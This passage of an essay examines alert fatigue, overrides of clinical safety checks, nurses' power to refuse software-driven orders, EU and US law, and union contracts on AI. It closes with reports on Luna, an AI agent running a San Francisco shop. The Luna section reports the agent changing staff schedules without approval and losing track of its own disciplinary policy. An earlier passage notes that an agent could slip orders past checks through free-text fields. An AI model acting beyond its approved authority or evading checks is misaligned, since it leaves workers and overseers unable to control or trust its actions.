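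Many of these overrides are justified. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, the recorded allergy may be a mistake, or the physician may have no better drug to offer. The 2006 review, reprinted in full in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes a study in which reviewers agreed with 96 percent of physicians' decisions to override a valid alert. In another study, physicians overrode 48 percent of correct dose warnings for patients with kidney disease.

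In the three studies that also looked for harm, patients had adverse events after 2 to 6 percent of the overridden alerts, but many of these would have happened anyway. Two of the three assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8 percent of overrides, and the other found none. At the higher rate, a hospital whose physicians override 500 alerts a day would have four preventable adverse events a day.

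*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The study covered the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68 percent of their overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Typical clinicians may do better than these 62.

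The type of alert makes a large difference. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and counted how often each type of alert improved prescribing. The table combines their results.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Studies in which the alerts improved prescribing |
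|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% | 4 of 4 |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | 6 of 7 |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% | 5 of 10 |

Clinicians override most alerts about allergies and doses, usually for acceptable reasons, yet those alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. So a high override rate doesn't show that an alert is useless. But most of the studies fell short on quality, and a benefit was less common in the randomized trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56).

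Some overrides that reviewers judge "appropriate" may not be. One of the most common reasons clinicians give for an override is "will monitor", and reviewers generally accept it. In a thesis, Van der Sijs checked whether the monitoring happened at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Some drug combinations slow the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) shows whether this is happening. Over six months, only 33 percent of the patients whose physicians overrode a warning about these combinations had an ECG within a month. Among patients with ECGs from before and after the override, 31 percent had a change large enough to put them at risk. Physicians ordered ECGs more often for patients with more risk factors, so the share was probably lower among the other patients, but this can't be confirmed without their ECGs.

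### Why people stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, in which case the hospital should show fewer. Or they may get used to alerts they see often, in which case the hospital should change how alerts look or retire old ones.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower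 for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders can eventually reduce the number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts it 40 percent of the time. With three per visit, she accepts about 20 percent of them, or 0.59 per visit. With five, she accepts about 10 percent, or 0.48 per visit. The clinicians in the study typically got about three. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in ways the statistical adjustment doesn't fully capture, such as having sicker patients.

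The second explanation had less support. Clinicians' acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly have declined, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them. About a third of the drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

A narrow alert can hold people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60 percent of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024. They also seem to have read the alerts, since they accepted 96 percent when the patient had no earlier prescription for such a painkiller and 40 percent when the patient had one. A physician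 who sees that a patient has already taken the drug without trouble has a reason to continue it, though not necessarily a good one.

That pattern supports a warning from Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026). In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, they found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. Most relied on figures such as override rates. If clinicians were simply worn out, they argue, they should override every type of alert at about the same rate. When clinicians wrongly override one type more than others, they may be misjudging that particular risk, and reducing the number of alerts won't correct that. Ray and colleagues would instead measure fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline.

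### Alerts that a nurse has to answer

A physician can dismiss a drug alert with a click, but nurses often have to check the patient in person. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its monitoring systems and watches them continuously.

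If Mitchell's estimate is right, half of these alerts are real, which makes them far more accurate than most drug alerts and reckless to ignore. But a nurse who gets 12 in a shift and spends ten minutes on each loses an hour to false alarms, and she may not have an hour if a patient is unstable. Spending 20 seconds on a drug alert may be worthwhile even if it is right only 5 percent of the time, while an alert that is right half the time may not justify leaving a patient who is getting worse. So a hospital has to consider an alert's accuracy together with how long it takes to check and what the nurse would have to leave to check it.

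UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said its alerts reported that vital signs had changed without giving specifics, so she often followed them up and found nothing. Managers had told nurses that the sensor could help catch strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, and could not detect early signs such as slurred speech. The hospital saw no clear advantage in the alerts and dropped the device.

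UC Davis's experience seems fairly typical. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them and positive in 14. In some hospitals, staff deliberately turned the alarms off.

### Blocking the order

If clinicians ignore warnings, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks an order unless they meet set conditions. Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a slightly weaker version, a "nearly hard stop", in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007, according to Penn Medicine.

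The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called this one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter". The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new block or to the hospitals' usual practice. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, clinicians who were blocked could continue only by calling the pharmacy.

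The block worked. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of the blocks, compared with 14 percent of the alerts in the other group. After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients had gone without a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block's benefit was so obvious that withholding it from half of the clinicians would be unethical.

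The trial can't show whether the board was right to stop it, because the board had to weigh the delays against bleeding, which the trial didn't measure. The block appeared 194 times, and clinicians gave up 111 of those orders. At the other group's rate, they would have given up about 26, so the block prevented roughly 85 combinations and caused four delays, or about 21 prevented combinations for each delay. If a delay does as much harm as a serious bleed, the block is worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of the prevented combinations would have caused a serious bleed. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, although Strom noted that some patients need both drugs.

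Many infusion pumps compare the programmed dose with limits the hospital has set. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 93 percent of the soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced fewer than one in ten alerts but accounted for 68 percent of what the researchers called "good catches".

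That comparison overstates how well hard limits work. The researchers, who work for the medical device company Baxter, counted every attempt that hit a hard limit as a catch, since the nurse could not go ahead as programmed. The data don't show whether the original dose was wrong. Staff also ran the pump without the safety software for 542,000 infusions, about 4 percent of the total, and the data don't show how often they did so to get around a hard limit.

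### Ways around the checks

People get around order entry software in similar ways. In *The Vulnerabilities of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, Slight, Eguale and colleagues asked clinicians to enter errors from real incident reports as orders for imaginary patients. They tested 13 systems at 16 sites in the United States and Canada in 2011 and 2012.

One test order was for 100 milligrams of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which is a thousand times the intended dose of 100 micrograms. Some systems listed the drug only in its usual strength, which should have made the mistake difficult, but testers got around this by choosing "other" from the menu, changing the default unit, or typing the dose into a field for instructions. Another order was for daily methotrexate for a patient with arthritis, who should take it weekly. It went through easily in every system but one, which required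 special authorization for daily doses.

The systems often had the right check but did not apply it. In one, a red warning appeared for a related drug when a tester chose an allergy from a list, but not when the tester typed the same allergy as free text. One hospital had switched off the check for duplicate orders in part of its system to reduce the "noise", apparently without the testers knowing. In another system, an upgrade had turned off every alert, and nobody noticed for six months, until the researchers arrived.

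Testers knew the orders were wrong and had instructions to get them through, so the study can't show how often this happens by accident. Slight and colleagues point out that correct doses were often easier to enter than wrong ones, as they should be in a good design. But some of the tricks came from everyday practice. Physicians who wanted a diabetic patient to take different doses of the same drug in the morning and evening ordered one under the brand name and the other under the generic name to avoid the duplicate alert. Their reason was sound, but the trick would also avoid the alert for a real duplicate. Several testers ignored good warnings and said "the pharmacists would catch" any mistake.

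Automated drug cabinets on hospital wards let nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. This override is necessary in emergencies, but *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses also use it when the need isn't urgent, partly because of queues and confusing rules. Shortening the queues may reduce overrides more than adding another warning would.

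### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts, but clinicians struggle to agree on which ones to drop. Van der Sijs asked 18 physicians and six hospital pharmacists at Erasmus about 24 interaction alerts that accounted for most of the overrides there. The respondents did not unanimously agree to turn off any of the alerts across the hospital, and a quarter of the respondents, all physicians, wanted to keep every alert. They were most willing to drop the alerts that people overrode most often, rather than those officially rated least serious. Residents wanted to drop more alerts than specialists did, although residents probably needed them more.

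Hospitals can avoid some of this argument by showing an alert without requiring the physician to respond. Slight and colleagues mention an institution that could cut its interruptions by about a third if it did this with 33 drug-interaction alerts. In the review of 69 studies, all four that examined passive alerts found better prescribing, but none of the four was a randomized trial.

Grading alerts by severity has mixed results. In one hospital in the 2006 review, physicians overrode 27 percent of the most serious overdose alerts and 53 percent of the milder ones. For drug interaction alerts, the difference was much smaller, at 85 and 93 percent. When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of alerts, physicians were better informed but overrode more of them. The extra overrides may have been sensible if the labels showed which alerts were minor. Labels can also confuse people. One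 of Slight's testers couldn't tell whether a red "Not recommended" was worse than an orange "Extreme Caution".

Sending the alert to the right person looks more promising. Some drugs, such as iron and certain antibiotics, work poorly when taken together, so nurses have to give them hours apart. At Erasmus, the software alerted the physician but not the nurse who gave the drugs. On eight wards, physicians entered the wrong times for 98 percent of these pairs, and nurses gave 56 percent at the wrong times. The researchers then taught the staff about the problem, handed out a table of the required gaps and gave daily feedback. The share given at the wrong times fell to 36 percent and was 39 percent two years later, when the table was still hanging in many medication rooms. Physicians were still entering the wrong times for 87 percent of the pairs, so the nurses were making most of the corrections.

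A second attempt on all 28 wards, with less teaching and no new table, had no effect. Head nurses and senior physicians also refused to make nurses formally responsible for the timing, because they thought physicians should prescribe correctly. The alert did not help physicians do that. In 17 percent of cases it appeared even though the times were right, and physicians had to scroll down to find the recommended gap. The buttons let them cancel the new order, stop the old one or ignore the alert, but not change the time.

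Prescribing improved in six of seven studies of dose limits. This makes sense because software can compare a number with a range without knowing much about the patient. A dose limit would not have blocked the fluids that the sepsis protocol called for in the case of Hart's patient, because the amount was normal.

AI could filter alerts by learning which ones matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, reports that software that learns how individual prescribers respond has proved feasible at single sites. That is far from showing that it protects patients. A filter that learns from the alerts physicians dismiss will also learn to hide the dangers they wrongly dismiss. This worries me more for drug interactions than for allergies, because clinicians' overrides are least reliable for interactions.

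Such a filter can still help if it makes people read the remaining alerts. Suppose five of every 100 alerts are important, and physicians heed only one of those five. A filter removes 80 of the 95 useless alerts and, by mistake, one of the important ones. That leaves 19 alerts, four of them important. Patients are better off if physicians now heed more than one of those four, and they may well do so, because about one in five alerts is now important instead of one in 20. A hospital could test this by running the filter on some wards and checking which alerts it hid.

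### When an agent asks for approval

When an agent asks a person to approve its draft, the request is itself an alert. These requests are probably less likely than drug alerts to flag a real problem, because a drug alert appears when the software has found some reason for concern, while many approval requests appear for every action of a certain kind. If one request in 100 is harmful, a person who approves them all is right 99 times.

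An approval rate therefore shows as little as an override rate does. Ancker and colleagues studied reminders, not approvals, but their results give some reason to expect that people will read requests less carefully as they get more of them, particularly if an agent keeps asking about the same patient. Blocking the agent until someone responds can delay treatment that a patient needs, which is the drawback Strom's team found.

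Agents may also bypass the software's checks. In Slight's tests, the software often gave no alert when people typed drug names, doses or allergies as free text. If an agent puts part of an order in a comment field, the software may not check that part, and the physician may approve the order believing that the lack of an alert means it did.

Hospitals can test approvals much as Slight and colleagues tested order systems, by planting wrong drafts for imaginary patients among real drafts and counting how many the reviewers stop. Even a small test can expose a serious problem. If reviewers approve all 20 planted errors, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that they catch fewer than one in seven such errors.

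## Who may refuse an instruction, and who does?

A nurse who notices that an order is wrong still has to be able to stop it. Adam Hart was able to refuse the fluids, but Scientific American reports that his objection came across as defiance at the time. People who have the right to refuse may not use it, because refusing can still have bad consequences for them.

### What a refusal costs

The most common obstacle to querying an order is lack of time. Suppose a nurse can spare half an hour per shift to query orders, and one in ten of her doubts is justified. If each query takes ten minutes, she can make three and will stop a wrong order about once every three shifts. If someone answers each query within two minutes, she can make 15 and stop one or two wrong orders per shift. The real gain would be smaller, because she would raise her strongest doubts first and might not have 15 doubts in a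 shift.

A person who refuses an instruction may also have to write down her reasons. For example, clinicians who give a sepsis patient less than the full volume of fluid must document why in order to pass the Medicare sepsis measure.

Refusing an instruction can also draw disapproval from colleagues and managers. Hofling's nurses said doctors got annoyed when anyone refused an order. Melissa Beebe, who questioned the BioButton sensor at UC Davis, felt that managers saw nurses like her as resistant to technology. One expert who criticized unvalidated hospital AI would speak to Scientific American only anonymously, for fear of professional repercussions.

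Finally, the machine's instruction may be correct. If a nurse withholds fluids and the patient dies of sepsis, she has to defend a personal decision that no protocol supports. Experiments on penalties for departing from a machine suggest that people take this risk into account.

Some nurses say they have no way to refuse. National Nurses United, a large US nurses' union, surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024, and 29 percent said they could not override AI software when they disagreed with how it had classified a patient. The union campaigns against such software, and its members may not be typical of nurses, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

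### Warnings that only the doctors saw

People can also have the authority to question an order but lack the information to do so. Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, studied a 17-bed ward for newborns in Hamadan, Iran. The ward's software checked each order for an antibiotic or a seizure drug against guidelines, using details such as the baby's weight, age and kidney function. If the dose or frequency was wrong, it suggested a correction and explained why.

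For two months, resident physicians typed their own orders, and nurses checked and countersigned them. The residents disliked the typing, so the hospital had them write orders on paper for a second two-month period. Nurses typed the orders in, and the residents checked and signed them on the screen.

| | Residents typed, nurses signed | Nurses typed, residents signed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs ordered | 2,357 | 2,297 |
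| Dosing errors | 419 (17.8%) | 372 (16.2%) |
| Corrected after a warning | 106 | 186 |
| Caught later by staff | 12 | 11 |
| Reached the patient | 301 (12.8%) | 175 (7.6%) |
| Share of warnings heeded | 44% | 68% |

Residents received the warnings in both periods, so the improvement doesn't show that nurses handled them better than doctors did. The timing of the warnings changed. In the first period they interrupted residents who were trying to finish typing, and in the second they appeared when residents had stopped to check the order. The total number of errors hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from residents heeding more warnings.

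The comparison has weaknesses. The two periods were months apart, and the residents may have learned to trust the software in the meantime. They also knew researchers were studying them, and they had a reason to make the new arrangement look good because it spared them the typing.

The residents didn't want their mistakes exposed, so they had insisted that the nurses not see the warnings. In the second period, residents went ahead despite 107 warnings, and the nurses who prepared the drugs couldn't tell that there had been any. Staff caught only about 4 percent of the errors that got past the warnings in the first period and 6 percent in the second. Seeing that a resident had ignored a warning would have shown a nurse which dose to check. Without that, she could question a dose only if she knew the right amount of the antibiotic for that particular baby.

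Showing her the warning might not have been enough, though. Kazemi and colleagues describe Iranian hospitals as very hierarchical, with nurses at the bottom, and the study didn't test whether nurses would have challenged a resident who ignored a warning.

The second arrangement is similar to having software draft an order and a physician sign it. But the residents in Hamadan were checking orders they had just written, so they knew what the screen should show, whereas a physician who signs an agent's draft may have nothing to compare it with.

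### Nurses who had to call the doctors

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses received sepsis warnings from a program and had to persuade doctors to consider them. The program, Sepsis Watch, has scored emergency patients' risk of sepsis every hour since November 2018. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on a tablet in another part of the building. When the program flagged a patient as high risk, a nurse read the chart and phoned the senior physician in the emergency department, who decided whether to treat.

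Nurses don't normally call senior physicians they have never met to suggest a diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one who recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?"

In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven of the physicians. To make the calls go well, the nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time. Some mentioned a detail from the chart early on to show that they had read it. Physicians sometimes asked why the program rated a patient high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them because the program gave no reasons.

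Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation*. Sepsis Watch disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses had to repair them before the warnings could be useful. Hospitals often overlook this work. A hospital that judged Sepsis Watch only by the accuracy of its scores would miss much of what made it usable.

The physicians could decline a warning in a sentence, without arguing for their decision, whereas Hart had to argue for anything other than fluids. Their three possible answers were to start the sepsis protocol, keep watching the patient, or rule sepsis out. Even so, nurses told Sandhu that some physicians had worried at first about a malpractice suit if they declined to treat someone who then developed sepsis.

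The nurses had less freedom to disagree. One said she didn't argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. That was sensible at Duke, where the physician usually had better information. In Henderson, Hart had examined the patient but was told to follow what was on the screen.

Passing warnings through a nurse also had drawbacks. Nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which delayed warnings that were valuable mainly because they came early. Physicians said a call got their attention better than a pop-up alert, but they found the calls disruptive. The hospital later stopped requiring a call when the physician had already started treatment or ruled out sepsis. Sandhu interviewed only 15 people, four of whom had helped design the program, so the interviews may make it sound better than it was.

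### Practicing how to object

Hospitals sometimes teach staff the two-challenge rule, a method from aviation for challenging a superior. A person who sees a danger states the concern, states it again if nobody responds, and then takes it to someone with more authority. If Hart had used the rule, he would have called the physician himself after the charge nurse repeated her instruction.

The evidence that such training works is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put anesthesia trainees through a simulated operation, taught them the rule, and then ran a second simulation, in which the trainees challenged their superiors better. But the study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized experiment with 71 practicing anesthesiologists and found that a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference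 to what they did in a simulated emergency.

Neither experiment can show what happens on a ward, where the superior is a real person the nurse has to work with the next day. Training can teach people what to say when they refuse an instruction, but refusing still causes delay and carries a risk of blame.

### What the law protects

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to improve conditions for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. About 43 million people in the EU do this kind of work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). This kind of work has spread from food delivery to health and care.

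The directive requires companies to have qualified staff monitor the software that manages workers. These staff must have the authority to override its decisions, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Equinet (2024), a network of European equality bodies, explains that workers can also ask for the reasons behind a decision and have it reviewed. If a decision violated a worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

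The person overseeing the software has a protected power to override it, while the courier who receives the instruction gets a review afterwards, which can take two weeks. That may be good enough for a suspended account, but it is far too long for a courier who has to decide within minutes whether a delivery is safe. These rules may cover a nurse who finds shifts through an app, but they do not cover an ordinary hospital employee.

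EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1, and Lithuania was apparently the fourth (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The European Commission has urged the others to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Until those countries put the directive into national law, their workers generally can't enforce it against a private company.

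The EU's AI Act applies to more workplaces than the directive does. It covers "high-risk" systems, including some that assign work based on people's behavior and some that triage emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, and employers must give those people the training and authority to do so. The Act also lists automation bias as something overseers should know about. Unlike the directive, however, its articles on human oversight don't protect overseers from punishment for an override.

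The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties in workplace and triage systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the right to refuse an instruction depends largely on the state. Texas has a "safe harbor" law that predates today's hospital AI. A nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to the patient can ask for a review by a committee of her peers, and her employer may not retaliate against her for asking. She has to make the request when she gets the assignment. The law applies whether a person or a program made the assignment, so it seems to cover an order like the one Hart received. Utah's draft language on clinical AI is narrower, because it covers the clinician who reviews an output but not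 the nurse who receives the resulting instruction.

### What the New York nurses won

Nurses can also negotiate a right to override AI. Nearly 15,000 of them went on strike in New York City in January 2026, partly over the use of AI. Gothamist reports that the agreement at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, lets employees use their clinical judgment to override patient care decisions supplied by AI. Under the agreement at Mount Sinai Hospital, AI will support nurses and the hospital will notify the union before introducing technology that affects their work. Nurses at both ratified their contracts by February 11, according to *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), a statement from their union, NYSNA.

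NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses, the last of New York City's striking nurses to return to work, ratified a contract on February 21 after 41 days on strike, according to WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026). Schreiber's *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (2026) reports that the contract lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use clinical judgment. Schreiber, who writes for a socialist website that opposed the deal, objects that the contract doesn't protect jobs, because management only has to "meet and discuss" the matter with the union if AI directly reduces the number of employees.

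WABC calls this the first contract with protections against AI, but Healthcare Brew reports that nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, had already added such protections to their contract in 2024.

These clauses settle whether a nurse may override the software, but they are less clear about whether she can be disciplined for doing so. National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge", but none of the published accounts of the New York contracts mentions such a promise. A union nurse can usually contest unfair discipline through a grievance, but only after she has been disciplined.

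A right to override also disappears if the hospital eliminates the job of the person who holds it. In July, the nurses' union NYSNA accused Montefiore of planning to replace with AI software 12 nurses who read patients' charts and argue with insurers that refuse to pay for care (*The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!*, 2026). If the software took over the whole task, none of these nurses would be left to use the override clause in their new contract. The union says the plan violates that contract, and one of the nurses asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". The statement gives only the union's side.

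### Ways to make refusal cheaper

A hospital can reduce the cost of refusing in several ways, and each deals with a different part of it.

The simplest option is to give the nurse a named person to call. This saves time, and she can ask a question without being certain, because someone else can make the decision. It works only if that person answers quickly and can change the order. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians could call the pharmacy about a blocked order, but four patients still went without a drug they needed. The hospital also needs a second person to call at night, in case the first physician is asleep or in surgery.

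Departing from an instruction takes no extra work if following it requires the same paperwork. Suppose nurses follow 90 of every 100 sepsis flags and depart from ten, and each written reason takes a minute. Requiring a reason for every decision, instead of only for departures, would increase the writing from ten minutes to 100, most of it spent explaining why they followed the protocol. Those explanations would soon become boilerplate. It makes more sense to reduce the paperwork for both choices, as Duke did by offering three answers that took about the same effort. A nurse could add a reason if she thought the next person needed to know it.

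Protection from punishment eases the fear of losing a job, and it matters most when the nurse's own supervisor gave the order. It doesn't save time or stop a colleague from being annoyed. Some protections help the nurse more than the patient. National Nurses United tells members who object to a technology on safety grounds to fill in a form recording that they took an assignment despite their objection. The form warns the hospital and may help the nurse if something goes wrong, but if she carries out a wrong order, the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

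The hospital can also review refusals afterwards, which lets it correct a bad protocol and could give clinicians the feedback that Duke's physicians asked for on the cases they had missed. But a review can become another penalty. If a committee examines every refusal and never looks at the orders people followed, nurses will learn to follow orders to avoid the committee. The committee should therefore examine a random sample of both refusals and followed orders.

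The reviewers also have to judge a refusal by what the nurse knew at the time. Suppose she holds every order that she thinks has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Even if her estimates are accurate, on average seven in ten of them will turn out to be right, and a manager who counts only her mistakes will think she has poor judgment. But if carrying out a wrong order does 20 times as much harm as delaying a right one, ten such holds prevent an average of 60 units of harm and cause seven.

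No trial seems to have compared these designs. Naming a person to call is probably the best place to start, because it is the only one of the four that helps the nurse settle her doubt before the patient gets the drug. Protection and review matter more over time, because nurses are unlikely to keep calling if they see a colleague suffer for it.

Unions have also tried to involve nurses earlier. NYSNA says committees controlled by staff nurses have pushed back against unsafe or ineffective technology in New York. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes the 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions as the first comprehensive attempt by a major healthcare employer to give workers a say in AI from the start. If a nurse on such a committee had asked how the sepsis protocol would affect dialysis patients, Hart might not have had to refuse it.

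### When people refuse good instructions

One risk of making refusal easy is that people will ignore correct instructions. Sepsis can kill a patient while staff debate the diagnosis, and a protocol exists partly to avoid that debate. The Hamadan results support this concern. The software compared each dose with guidelines that specialists had approved, but residents could dismiss its warnings freely. They dismissed 56 percent of them in the first period, and hundreds of wrong doses reached newborns.

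But the residents heeded far more warnings in the second period, even though dismissing one was just as easy. If the change in timing was responsible, the problem had been inattention, and making them justify each dismissal might only have produced hasty justifications.

The objection is also weaker if the nurse can only hold an order while she calls a physician, not replace it. The hospital can then set the length of the hold to suit the treatment, since a five-minute delay matters far less for a routine antibiotic than for a patient whose heart has stopped.

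Reviews can then show whether people are refusing too often. If nurses hold 40 orders from one alert and two prove wrong, the hospital should show the nurses that record and may want to shorten the hold. If 25 prove wrong, it should fix the alert.

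## How an agent should word, track and withdraw its instructions

People would have fewer instructions to refuse if agents worded their instructions carefully and kept track of them. An agent at a shop in San Francisco does neither, which causes problems even though none of its instructions is dangerous.

### The shop that Luna runs

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market. Its manager is Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company asked Luna to set up a profitable store and gave it a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes.

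Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name about two weeks after the opening, says the agent could hire people, set their shifts, message them and access the bank account. It had changed employees' schedules that week without anyone's approval. The post also addresses whether it could fire them: "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly".

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the shop's staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Luna gives the instructions, but the lab is responsible for them. Lee and colleagues described this gap between authority and accountability.

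The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. A request like that doesn't assign the work to anyone. If three people each have an even chance of coming in, the chance that nobody comes is one in eight, and the chance that at least two come is one in two.

In June, two doctors tried to buy something from the shop, where customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorized it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs they bought arrived broken. The employee could have completed the sale in a minute with a standing instruction for when Luna was unreachable.

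### The forgotten attendance policy

Luna wrote a handbook before it hired anyone. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that, under this handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, and repeated violations after that could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. If those shifts were spread evenly over the shop's first four months, the employee was late more than four times a month, so the first warning was due within weeks.

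Luna had lost track of the policy. Andon Labs wrote in an August 14 post that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory", according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). Someone at the lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company's post described the case as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

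Accounts differ on whether Luna warned the employee first. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* report months of escalating warnings and extra training, while Goryachev writes that Luna never issued a warning. TechFeed, in a Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna at first recommended a formal warning, and a lab staff member told it that it had already given warnings. The most likely explanation is that Luna objected to some of the late arrivals but kept no record it could use later. If so, it couldn't tell which step of its policy came next.

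Luna's replies may also have weakened the policy. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (LobsterBlog, 2026), a newsletter that relies on TIME's report, says that Luna answered "no worries" all 27 times that staff came in late. That is hard to reconcile with escalating warnings, and the newsletter is a weak source. But if Luna did write this, the employee could reasonably have concluded that it had excused the lateness, and the handbook counted only unexcused late arrivals. Luna would then have unintentionally withdrawn the rule, and the lab would have enforced it without telling anyone that it applied again.

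The employee was confused about the rules and also disregarded an instruction. Barmann reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the store. A colleague told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. If a manager loses track of its instructions, people may stop taking them seriously, and then they may ignore important ones.

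The dismissal is weak evidence of what an agent would decide on its own, because the lab reminded Luna of the rule, raised the question of the employee's fit and supplied the history, all of which pointed toward dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

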